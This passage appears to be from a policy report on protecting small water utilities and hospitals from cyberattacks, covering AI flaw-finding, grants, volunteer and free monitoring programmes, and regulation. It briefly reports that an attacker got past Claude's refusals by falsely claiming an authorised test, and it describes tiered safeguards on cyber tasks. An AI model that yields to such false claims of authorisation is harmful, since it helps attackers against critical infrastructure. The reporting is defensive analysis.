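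Using more providers also costs more. If the 100 towns split into four groups and each group hired its own monitoring team of five, the yearly cost per town would rise from $6,000 to $24,000. Keeping one provider but giving each group separate accounts costs much less, because the towns can still share a monitoring team. Separate accounts would keep an intruder who stole one group's password out of the other three groups, but they would not stop an intruder who found a flaw in the software that controls all four.

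## Can AI protect organisations that have no security staff?

The best protection against a flaw in an MSP's management software is for the software's maker to find and fix it before an attacker finds it, and AI has made finding flaws much easier. A town without security staff could benefit just by installing the update. But small operators often get updates late or not at all, and few can run defensive AI themselves.

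### What AI can do for a defender

Murphy and Stone expect AI to expose badly defended organisations to more attacks. But they also say it can help defenders by writing and testing fixes, checking new code for mistakes before release, keeping an inventory of an organisation's computers and programs, and monitoring a network for intruders.

Companies that write software get the most direct benefit from better code and faster fixes. For example, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Anyone who installed the new version got all the fixes at once.

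Old code is harder to improve. Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025 that most code in use was not newly written, and that AI was much worse at revising old programs than at writing new ones. AI has improved since, and Anthropic now lists rebuilding old programs in safer languages among the uses of its models. A water plant would still need the manufacturer of its controller to rebuild the software, and someone to install it.

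Many water utilities do not know everything on their own networks. AI can read network records and list the devices that appear in them. When a supplier announces a flaw, the list shows whether the utility has the affected product. It can also show that a flaw does not matter because nobody has turned on the faulty feature. Murphy and Stone think such a list could have revealed the forgotten system that let attackers into Equifax.

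They also expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in monitoring, because defenders control their own networks and an intruder has to do something noticeable, such as copying or encrypting files. But somebody has to respond to the alarm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a town suffers one intrusion in ten years and its AI monitor raises one false alarm a month. The plant operator would get 120 false alarms for each real one and would probably stop responding to them. The AI could disconnect suspicious computers without asking, but a mistake might stop a pump or leave a nurse without patient records. An outside firm with staff on duty at night is better placed to use such a tool.

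Murphy and Stone answer the optimistic case mainly by arguing that defensive AI takes money and effort to adopt. Programmers use a fairly small number of languages, so a tool that checks code for one company will usually work for another. Networks differ much more, so somebody has to connect an inventory or monitoring tool to each one, then keep it working and pay for its continuous use. Organisations that already struggle to staff security will therefore benefit mostly through their suppliers' updates. If they wait for a wave of attacks before investing, they may have to compete with everyone else for the same specialists.

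Security researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expected AI to favour defenders in the long run, but only after two to three years in which attackers are ahead in automation. That period is likely to last longer for a utility that replaces its control equipment every few decades.

### Trials, and the risk to plant data

No published trial seems to measure how well defensive AI works at a small utility, hospital or town hall. The successes that AI companies report come from larger organisations. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, and businesses used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The bank had staff who could act on a warning, and the businesses were fixing their own code. A town clerk usually can't change the town's billing program, even if an AI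 model finds a flaw in it.

Anthropic says it has offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). That figure doesn't show how many states accepted, or whether any help reached small towns. A state could run a good trial fairly simply by giving AI tools to half of a group of similar towns, then comparing the two halves a year later on how quickly they installed patches and how much equipment they had left exposed.

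Utilities also take a risk when they buy AI products for other purposes, such as predicting when a pump will fail. Danahy's *Rough Water Ahead* reports that in June 2026 the EPA and WaterISAC, the water sector's information centre, described AI suppliers that had asked for utilities' complete historical records of flow rates, storage levels and equipment running times. Danahy works for a security company, but the cases come from the EPA and WaterISAC.

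An AI supplier could hold records from hundreds of utilities in one place. An attacker who obtained them could learn which pump a town cannot do without and when its tank is lowest. ZionSiphon, the malware aimed at Israeli water plants, failed largely because its author lacked this kind of information about a real plant.

A utility can reduce the risk by sending only the readings the product needs, providing a copy rather than a live connection, and requiring the supplier to delete the data when the contract ends. Somebody has to make those decisions, but Danahy cites an AWWA finding that 49% of utilities have no active policy on AI. AI products can also have vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, counts 28 that attackers have exploited.

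### From discovery to a small plant

Project Glasswing provides the best public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to the Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Such flaws matter to small operators because suppliers build open-source software into their products, including industrial controllers.

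Anthropic reported 37,966 findings in open-source software by 2 November. Its public ledger listed 7,349 of them, which *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down as follows.

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
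| Withdrawn | 419 |

Checking reports causes the first delay. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It also sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, and had sent nearly 5,000 by October. This is faster but leaves the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 examined by early November, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, six described minor ones and nine were still undecided, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

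Severity ratings add to the work. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If nearly everything is rated high or critical, the rating doesn't help a volunteer decide what to fix first. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

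The ledger recorded only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. But the ledger's total of 217 fixes is probably too low. In September, Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes when the ledger showed only 202, and VulnCheck has since traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

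Anthropic says that Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). The figure comes from a survey of some partners and does not show how many flaws they fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier complained in June that the company withheld the details outsiders would need to judge such claims. The public record is good evidence that flaws in open-source software are being found faster than they are fixed, but it provides much less evidence about commercial products.

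After maintainers fix an open-source component, every supplier that uses it still has to add the new version to its product, test the result and send it to customers. However, Udinmwen (2026) reports that 42% of the security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix, so a utility could install every available patch on the day it came out and still have those flaws.

AI may help suppliers catch up on patches, but they can't safely skip testing, especially for equipment such as machines that dose chlorine. The Hacker News cites research by the security company Veracode in which about 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk, though these were general programming tasks, not patches for pumps.

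The last steps of an update happen at the plant. Somebody has to see the announcement, work out whether the plant has the affected version, save a copy of the current program and choose a time when the equipment can stop. Small utilities rarely have a spare controller for testing, so the first test may be on the one running the town's supply. If only the integrator can install the update, the plant has to wait for a visit.

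Even organisations with more staff are slow to patch. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). In any month, close to 40% of the organisations Moody's examined had such a flaw that was more than 45 days old (SecureWorld, *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*). A researcher quoted by Axios saw an attacker produce a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was announced.

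Faster repair by suppliers would help little on its own, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If customers then take 87 days to install the patch, the whole process takes 101 days. If suppliers produced the patch in one day, the total would fall by 13%, to 88 days. If customers instead installed it within two weeks, the total would fall to 28 days, even if suppliers were no faster. The patching and installation figures describe different organisations and products, so the totals are only illustrative, but they support Murphy and Stone's argument that writing fixes is not the main bottleneck.

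### Which flaws should a small operator fix first?

By 9 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 vulnerabilities published that year, nearly twice the total for 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that at mid-year the total was running 46% above the forecast by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. It attributes the rise to AI-assisted discovery and to changes in how organisations report flaws.

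Attackers use very few of these flaws. Garrity divides the number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited by the number published in the same period. This ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The two counts cover partly different flaws, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published.

Knowing which flaws attackers exploit matters a great deal when time is short. Suppose that 200 new flaws affect a small hospital's products in a year and that attackers exploit about three of them, in line with the 1.4% share. The hospital's IT manager has time for 40 urgent patches. If the manager chooses at random, the patches will fix an average of 0.6 of the three exploited flaws. If half the flaws are rated high severity, including all three exploited ones, choosing at random from that half raises the average to 1.2. With a complete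 and timely list of exploited flaws, the manager could fix all three and have time left for other work.

CISA publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but it is incomplete and sometimes late. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy computers in the first half of 2026, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. Attackers began using about 23% of the flaws newly exploited in that period on or before the day the flaws were published, too early for any patching schedule to help. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it benefits from showing gaps in CISA's list, though it also offers its own list for free.

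By Garrity's count, publications rose by 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%, to 495. These figures do not suggest that AI has caused a matching surge in exploitation. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, so these flaws seem no more dangerous than others.

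However, the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Evidence of attacks can also take a long time to appear, and the figures end in June, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. So far, AI has increased the number of announcements small operators must sort through much more than the number of flaws attackers use against them.

### Who gets help from AI developers?

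Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations, including some in water, power and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town of 3,000 would not affect that many, but an attack on one of its suppliers might. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether they include companies that make billing software for towns or controllers for small plants.

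A newer programme focuses on industrial equipment. In October Anthropic began offering models, engineers and threat research to companies that protect critical infrastructure, including Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation. Rockwell's participation is promising because the company makes the PLCs that attackers took over in July 2026. But better code would not stop an attacker who logs in with a default password. Johnson quotes Anthropic's statement that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

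Anthropic plans to start with a small group of providers. According to *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026), it is unclear how these providers will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities, or who will pay for the computing. When it announced the programme, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. OpenAI has a similar access programme for defenders.

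Developers also try to keep attackers from using their models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work because a defender's request to test a network looks much like an attacker's. Security professionals can apply for three levels of access with fewer restrictions. In return, they accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026).

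Anthropic tested these restrictions on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks. The Hacker News reports that the model blocked every task at the first prompt for ordinary users, and 46 of the 50 for those with the lowest level of special access. Users approved to carry out authorised attacks met no blocks, and the model completed 34 tasks for them, as many as it did with no safeguards.

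Benchmarks understate how persistent real attackers are. The intruder in Mexico got past Claude's refusals by claiming to be doing an authorised test. Vetting should make that lie less likely to work, because Anthropic can ask who authorised the work. It also makes access harder for a legitimate managed service provider with three employees, and most small operators would have nobody qualified to apply.

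Monitoring and vetting don't work against attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and could release them without safeguards. Restrictions on closed models therefore give small operators limited time to improve their defences, and most will have to do so with their current staff.

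### Measures that need few staff

CISA thinks AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026). If so, removing an easy way into a plant works against attackers with or without AI. CISA's latest directive calls for patching some exploited flaws within three days. Ampyx, a consultancy, argues that owners can't patch control systems that quickly, so they should concentrate on keeping strangers from reaching the equipment, which they can control.

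American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* (2026) also gives first priority to disconnecting controllers and operator screens from the open internet. If staff need remote access, they can use a secure gateway that requires a second proof of identity. The table compares this with three other measures and gives rough estimates of the work each takes.

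| Measure | Work for the utility | Benefit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take controllers off the open internet | One visit to each site | Strangers cannot reach the controls directly | Entry through the office network or a contractor |
| Change default passwords | Minutes per device | Published passwords stop working | Stolen passwords and unpatched flaws |
| Buy equipment with safer factory settings | Almost none | New devices start out protected | Equipment already in use |
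| Rehearse manual operation | A few hours a year | Shorter outages | The break-in itself |

Disconnecting equipment also protects it from flaws that have no patch. Suppose a utility has 10 exposed controllers and disconnecting each one takes two hours. The whole job would take 20 hours and be done once. Installing 40 patches a year at three hours each would take 120 hours every year, and would leave the flaws that suppliers never fix. In its account of Glasswing's first weeks, Anthropic similarly recommends basic controls, partly because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

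Finding the equipment may be harder. Udinmwen reports that hundreds of water controllers are open to the internet and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities' knowledge. A manager can ask every contractor for a written list of its remote connections. Many of the PLCs attacked in July used cellular modems, which need a data plan, so a forgotten modem may show up on the utility's phone bill unless the contractor pays for the plan.

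Factory settings matter because many owners will never read security advice. A manufacturer could ship controllers that refuse outside connections until the owner sets a new password. This would protect thousands of buyers, including towns where nobody has heard of the risk. But an operator who loses the password may be locked out during an emergency, so the utility needs to keep a written copy in a safe place. Controllers also last for decades, so safer settings on new ones would take a long time to reach most plants.

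No measure will keep out every intruder. Geller (2026) reports in *Fitch explains how water, healthcare organizations can keep strong credit ratings* that analysts at the credit-rating agency Fitch consider resilience more important than prevention for water and health-care organisations. For a water plant, resilience means keeping a copy of each controller's program where an intruder cannot change it, and practising how to restore it. Danahy recommends rehearsing a bad case, with the controls locked and demand at its peak. A utility could start with a paper exercise and then run one pump by hand on a quiet day, which is less risky than switching off the whole plant's automation.

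The rehearsal should include checking the tank level and chlorine without the plant's computers. An altered control program can keep showing normal readings, so staff who know how to take over by hand may not notice that they need to.

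## What do grants, volunteers and free services achieve?

A utility can take a plant off the internet without a grant, but doing so adds work every week. Braham, a small Minnesota city, has kept its treatment plant disconnected since attackers stopped its pump in July 2026. Its two public works employees now have to go to the plant to make any change, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The mayor, Nate George, said another employee or new security technology would strain the budget, because the city depends on state aid that has stayed flat while costs have risen.

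Towns like Braham therefore need outside help. If they get a grant, they still have to find somebody who can spend it well. A free service does some of the work for them, but only while its sponsor keeps paying for it.

### Federal money since 2025

The main federal fund for this purpose is the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion for four years. States must direct at least 80% of the money to local services, and many have used it for statewide programmes, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). Towns may benefit from these programmes without applying for a grant themselves.

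The law, as quoted in a committee report from the U.S. Congress (2025), covers computer systems "owned or operated by, or on behalf of" governments. That includes the systems of a town's waterworks but generally not those of a private nonprofit hospital.

The programme's legal authority lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in November in the deal that ended a 43-day government shutdown, but StateTech (2025) reported that the deal provided no new grant funding. Congress extended it again, to the end of September 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal*. The House advanced a bill to fund the programme through 2033, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Quinlan (2026) in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*.

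It is less clear whether the grants were still authorised after September. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports extensions for several other cybersecurity measures, one of them until 11 December. *States to Congress* (StateTech, 2026) reports that in November technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to reauthorise the grants. Authorisation alone would not give states money to spend. They may still be using earlier awards, but there seems to be no public report of new money since the original $1 billion.

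In June a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, of which at least $240 million would have to go to local services. Divided equally among 18,000 organisations, that $240 million would be about $13,300 each, or roughly a ninth of a security specialist's $120,000 salary. States would get more for the money if they bought services for many towns at once.

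The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, provided free security resources and monitoring to 18,000 organisations, including public hospitals, utilities, schools and local governments. The federal government has withdrawn part of MS-ISAC's funding. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in June to restore it, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). The proposed federal support is $50 million a year, according to StateScoop coverage that Quinlan cites. That is about $2,800 for each of the 18,000 organisations.

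Governments can now use federal grant money to pay for MS-ISAC membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. Federal money used to provide this help free. A town may now have to apply for a federal grant to buy it, and the grant programme has no new money. It is unclear how many of the 18,000 have lost a service they relied on.

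CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has also lost roughly a third of its workforce to Trump administration cuts, according to Noyes (2026), in *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*, an opinion article by a Brookings Institution fellow. Federal News Network reported in *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) that the January 2026 spending agreement included money for CISA to fill "critical" positions. CISA still offers free services, but the Cyber Readiness Institute expects utilities to have more trouble as the agency relies on these services and stops funding associations that give hands-on help. That seems likely for a utility with one employee, who can read CISA's advice but may not have the time or skill to follow it.

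### The work of applying

State grants can be easier to get, but their requirements are still substantial. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Public Water Suppliers Cybersecurity Improvements Grant Program* requires a water supplier to have operational technology that presents a security risk. This condition is sensible, but a utility that has lost track of its equipment may have the most trouble showing that it qualifies, even though it may need the grant more than others do.

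New Hampshire reduced this problem by offering free cybersecurity assessments. The state set aside $2 million of federal pandemic-recovery money for water and wastewater projects. The state Department of Environmental Services' *Free Cybersecurity Assessments to Assist with Cybersecurity Implementation Grants* describes the assessment as the first step towards a grant. An outsider finds the gaps, and the utility can then apply for money to fix them. Utilities still have to hear about the scheme, however. The US Department of Agriculture's Rural Development arm acknowledges in *Cybersecurity for Rural Water and Wastewater Systems* that small utilities often feel they lack resources or do not know where to find them.

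Some grants also require the recipient to contribute part of the money, a condition that critics of the federal programme have objected to. If a $50,000 project requires a 20% contribution, the town has to find $10,000. A prosperous suburb can cover that from its budget, but a town that has just put off replacing a pump may have to turn down the other $40,000.

The larger difficulty comes after the project ends. A grant suits one-time purchases such as a firewall or a secure gateway, but somebody has to keep updating the firewall and reviewing who can use the gateway, and the supplier may charge a yearly fee. If the grant pays for three years of monitoring, the town has to find the money in the fourth year or lose the service, and a council that could not afford monitoring before the grant probably still won't be able to.

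### What volunteers can do

DEF CON Franklin pairs water utilities with volunteer security experts instead of giving them money. The project grew out of DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, and a cyber policy group at the University of Chicago. The National Rural Water Association (NRWA), whose state affiliates have more than 31,000 member utilities, chose the first six utilities, which are in Utah, Vermont, Indiana and Oregon. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2024) announced them in November 2024.

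The volunteers helped utilities set up basic protections, map their networks and write plans for responding to an attack. They had helped five utilities before the organisers began planning a large expansion, according to a summary on daily.dev. By August 2026 Franklin had recruited nearly 450 experts and was working in seven states, SiliconANGLE reported in *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). Published accounts give the number of volunteers and states much more often than the number of utilities whose security improved.

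Franklin had too few volunteers for the number of utilities that needed help. If each of the 450 volunteers helped two utilities a year, a hypothetical but generous rate, they would need about 50 years to help the roughly 45,500 American community water systems that serve fewer than 10,000 people. If a third of the volunteers left each year, Franklin would have to recruit 150 replacements a year to maintain that rate. Public accounts of the project don't include turnover figures.

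Turnover matters less for one-time fixes than for ongoing work. A default password stays changed after the volunteer who changed it leaves, but a network map goes out of date as soon as a contractor installs another modem, and a volunteer with a full-time job cannot monitor a plant every night.

Estonia gives its volunteers more support from the state. Noyes describes a cyber unit within the Estonian Defence League, a militia under the defence ministry. The unit's members are civilians with ordinary jobs who train with the state and respond to attacks. A permanent unit that trains regularly can keep its skills when members leave, which is harder for a group that matches strangers with utilities. The Estonian unit is still mainly for emergencies, so a small American utility relying on a similar one would also need someone to maintain its equipment the rest of the time. Noyes gives no figures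 on the unit's performance.

### The Water Watch Center

Franklin's organisers concluded that volunteers alone could not reach enough utilities. On 7 August 2026, 12 days after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems began, Franklin and the NRWA launched the Water Watch Center. It pays managed detection and response (MDR) firms to monitor water utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, at no charge to the utilities. The first five firms are Defendify, Legato Security, L1 Secure, Rapid7 and Sentinel Technologies.

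According to Cybersecurity Dive, volunteers connect a utility to one of the firms, which installs monitoring software on the utility's network. If the software detects a possible attack or a vulnerability, the firm alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility can then fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer to help. The firms also share what they learn with the NRWA, which plans to pass it on to WaterISAC after removing details that identify the utilities.

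This arrangement uses volunteers for occasional work and paid staff for overnight monitoring. It doesn't fully settle who acts on an alarm. Jake Braun, one of Franklin's founders, told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. "We can send them alerts all day," Braun said, but nobody would be free to deal with them. An MDR firm with permission to disconnect a computer could stop an intruder while those employees slept, but a firm allowed only to send reports would have to wait for them to act in the morning.

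Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group told SiliconANGLE that MDR helps only if it covers the operational equipment, because monitoring designed for office IT may miss a direct connection to a controller. Many of the controllers attacked in July connected straight to a cellular modem, so software on office computers would probably have missed those attacks. A single visit to disconnect such a modem may protect a utility more than a year of office monitoring.

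The organisers chose firms that already had water utilities as clients, and they want to compare how the firms work. The comparison could produce useful evidence if the center published how long each firm took to detect a test intrusion and how long the utility took to respond. Using five firms also limits how many utilities one compromised firm could expose.

Early efforts to recruit utilities have been based on more than need. The center is looking in particular for Maryland utilities that supply military and intelligence sites, according to HSToday's *Water Watch Center Launched to Defend Utilities Against Foreign Hacks*. Those utilities may be likelier targets for a foreign state, but an equally vulnerable plant that serves only a small town could wait longer for help.

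### How many utilities have working protection?

The center announced its first results on 20 November. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reported that more than 100 systems had contacted it since August. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reported that the center was already providing monitoring and assistance in 26 states. But *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026), from the AI-powered news digest Industrial Cyber Brief, described these as the states where utilities had contacted the center, and reported that the first systems were under continuous monitoring.

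These descriptions refer to different stages. If utilities in 26 states have enrolled, the total is at least 26, but fewer may have working monitoring. MATR's *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (2026) gives a total of more than 100, but this combines interested utilities with those already receiving help. No separate count of monitored utilities appears to be public.

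In an earlier programme, the Cyber Readiness Institute offered water utilities a free security course and counted how many utilities reached each stage. The numbers differed considerably between stages.

| Stage | Free training course | Water Watch Center, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | 113 utilities expressed interest | More than 100 |
| Enrolment | 72 began | At least 26, if utilities in 26 states have signed up |
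| Service delivered | 43 finished | First systems monitored, number unpublished |

Only 38% of the interested utilities finished the course. At that rate, 38 of the center's first 100 contacts would end up with working monitoring. The comparison is rough, since accepting monitoring may be easier than completing a course that was meant to take six weeks and usually took much longer.

Protecting all 100 would cover about 0.2% of the 45,500 eligible systems. At the rate of the first 15 weeks, the center would need about 130 years to hear from all 45,500. A new programme should speed up as more people learn about it, but this one would have to grow enormously to reach the "tens of thousands" of utilities that Braun wants to add.

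Who recruits a utility seems to matter. The Cyber Readiness Institute telephoned more than 1,000 utilities, but the calls led only a handful to start the course. More than half of those recruited through industry associations finished, compared with a third of the others. This counts in favour of the Water Watch Center, because rural utilities already know the NRWA.

The institute also reports that coaching greatly improved completion, with rates of 76.7% for utilities that had a coach and 23.3% for those without. These cannot be completion rates, because 60 of the 72 utilities had a coach, and 76.7% of 60 is 46, more than the 43 that finished. The percentages look like shares of the finishers, 33 with a coach and 10 without. If so, 55% of the coached utilities finished and 83% of the others did. The 12 that declined a coach may have been more confident to begin with, so coaching probably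 did no harm, but the pilot is poor evidence that it helped.

Finishing a course is a weak measure of security. More than 90% of the 57 survey respondents said they understood the basics better, and a similar share expected to act on the training. A better test would be whether they had changed their passwords six months later. Measuring how many attacks the training prevented would take a much larger study, because most small utilities go years without a serious attack, with or without help.

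### The yearly cost of covering everyone

The center has not published a price per utility. Suppose monitoring costs $6,000 a year, the amount each town paid in the earlier invented example of 100 towns sharing a team. Covering all 45,500 systems would then cost

45,500 × $6,000 = $273 million a year.

At $3,000 per utility, the total would be about $137 million, and at $12,000 it would be $546 million. Connecting the utilities is extra, and Braun called it one of the most expensive parts of the process. If a paid technician needed two days per utility at $1,000 a day, connecting them all would add $91 million. The first year would therefore cost $364 million, more than the associations requested in June for all state and local cybersecurity.

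Full coverage would also be wasteful. Monitoring at $6,000 costs $2 per resident in a town of 3,000, but $60 per resident in a system serving 100, which may have little more than a pump and a pressure switch to protect. The money would do more good if the center started with utilities whose equipment can be controlled remotely.

A town has limited reason to pay even the $2. If a serious attack costs it $125,000, monitoring at $6,000 a year must lower the yearly chance of such an attack by nearly five percentage points to pay for itself. Few towns are likely to face a risk high enough for monitoring to reduce it by that much. Most of the benefit goes to residents and hospitals, and that is a good argument for a public subsidy.

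For now the money comes from donors. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, gave the first money, and in August Braun was waiting to hear about two large grants. The center could sustain its current work but could not pay to extend it to tens of thousands of utilities. Braun wants Congress to fund the work by expanding the NRWA's existing contract under the Farm Bill, the main American law on agriculture. That would avoid setting up another grant programme for small utilities to apply to, though Congress would still have to renew the funding.

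### Free help from companies

In August, the White House also launched Project Watershed 250, which offers free security and AI tools to poorly funded water systems in Texas for six months, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems*. Thirteen companies are contributing, including Microsoft, Google, Dragos and Palo Alto Networks. A state agency, the Texas Cyber Command, runs the pilot, with CISA and the EPA as federal partners.

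Thirteen suppliers can offer a small utility far more than it could buy, but the utility would struggle to manage it all, because someone has to choose between overlapping products, connect them and answer their alarms. A six-month pilot is long enough to find exposed equipment and disconnect it. It is short for a monitoring service, because a utility that comes to depend on one may have to start paying or go without when the pilot ends.

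The White House plans to use the lessons from Texas to decide whether to expand the programme. It would learn most by recording each utility's exposed devices and unpatched flaws at the start, then checking again a year later, after the free period has ended. The number of participating utilities would measure only how many accepted a free service.

WaterISAC's current offer lasts longer but provides less. Small utilities that belong to the NRWA can get a year's free membership if they apply by the end of December (WaterISAC, 2026). Membership gives managers better information about threats, but they still have to act on it.

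Microsoft-funded security assessments have reached a much larger share of rural hospitals than the Water Watch Center has of small utilities. Private hospitals that the government grants don't cover can also get them. An assessment only identifies what needs fixing. Microsoft estimates that fixing the basic gaps would cost up to $75 million, about a quarter of what the associations requested for one year of state and local grants. A one-time grant could sensibly pay for those repairs, but round-the-clock monitoring would need new funding every year. A hospital that takes a discounted product from the company that assessed it may also find it hard to avoid later bills.

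### Sharing staff or merging utilities

Rural utilities already share some technical staff. Under a Department of Agriculture programme, "circuit riders" travel between small water systems and help with problems that local employees cannot solve. The National Rural Water Association has asked Congress to add riders who specialise in cybersecurity. A House bill from March 2025 would add them for systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute.

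A rider who spent two days at each utility and worked 200 days a year could visit 100 of them. Annual visits to all 45,500 would take 455 riders and cost about $55 million before travel, at $120,000 per rider. That is a fifth of the assumed cost of monitoring them all. A rider could find forgotten modems, change passwords and watch the operator run a pump by hand, then return the next year to see what had changed. Nobody would monitor the utilities between visits, but for a plant that has disconnected its controls, annual visits may be better value than monitoring.

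Circuit riders depend on Congress too. Water Finance & Management reported that funding for the existing programme stopped during the 2025 shutdown. Neighbouring towns can protect themselves from such gaps by hiring someone together. Fifteen towns of 3,000 people could employ one specialist for $8,000 a year each, or less than $3 per resident. They would have to agree on whose problems to handle first, and all 15 would lose their specialist if that person resigned.

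A shared employee can recommend that a town replace an old controller, but the town council still decides whether to pay for it. A merged utility has one budget and can replace the worst equipment first, wherever it is. It can also buy the same controllers for every plant and keep a spare for testing updates. Towns can merge their utilities without connecting their pipes, because one organisation can run several separate waterworks.

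The security savings from merging water utilities may not outweigh the drawbacks. Residents of a town with sound pipes may object to paying for a neighbouring town's leaks, and councils give up control of their water rates. If the merged utility uses the same controllers everywhere, they will also have the same flaws. Towns that are merging anyway, to share the cost of treatment or replace a retiring operator, can add a security specialist cheaply. Most others could arrange to share an employee much more quickly than they could merge.

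## Can regulation raise the minimum level of security?

Grants, volunteers and free services reach only the operators that ask for them. A legal duty would also cover managers who think their town is too small to attack. American water utilities must meet federal limits on contaminants, but no federal rule requires most of them to change default passwords. Large electricity companies have had mandatory security standards since the late 2000s.

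### Why electricity has binding rules and water does not

Congress authorised the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in one statute to set security standards for the bulk power system, and in another gave the Transportation Security Administration broad authority over pipelines, according to *Understanding the Cybersecurity Risks Flooding the Water and Wastewater Systems Sector* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Companies that break these rules can face fines. An industry body drafts the electricity standards and FERC approves them. They cover large power stations and high-voltage lines, but FERC's statute excludes local distribution. A small town's electricity utility can therefore be exempt from most of them, and a similar system for water might also leave out small operators.

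The Safe Drinking Water Act gives EPA much less power. Community systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computers, and write an emergency plan. Every five years they must review both and certify to EPA that they have done so. But a utility can record in its assessment that a pump controller still has its factory password and leave the password unchanged without breaking any rule.

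*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) says that EPA can also order action on critical flaws in an emergency. It counts some 45,000 systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, many of them outside the agency's authority. GAO's percentages imply a number closer to 40,000, but either figure would be most of the country's water systems. Braham, with about 1,700 residents, is well below the 3,300 threshold.

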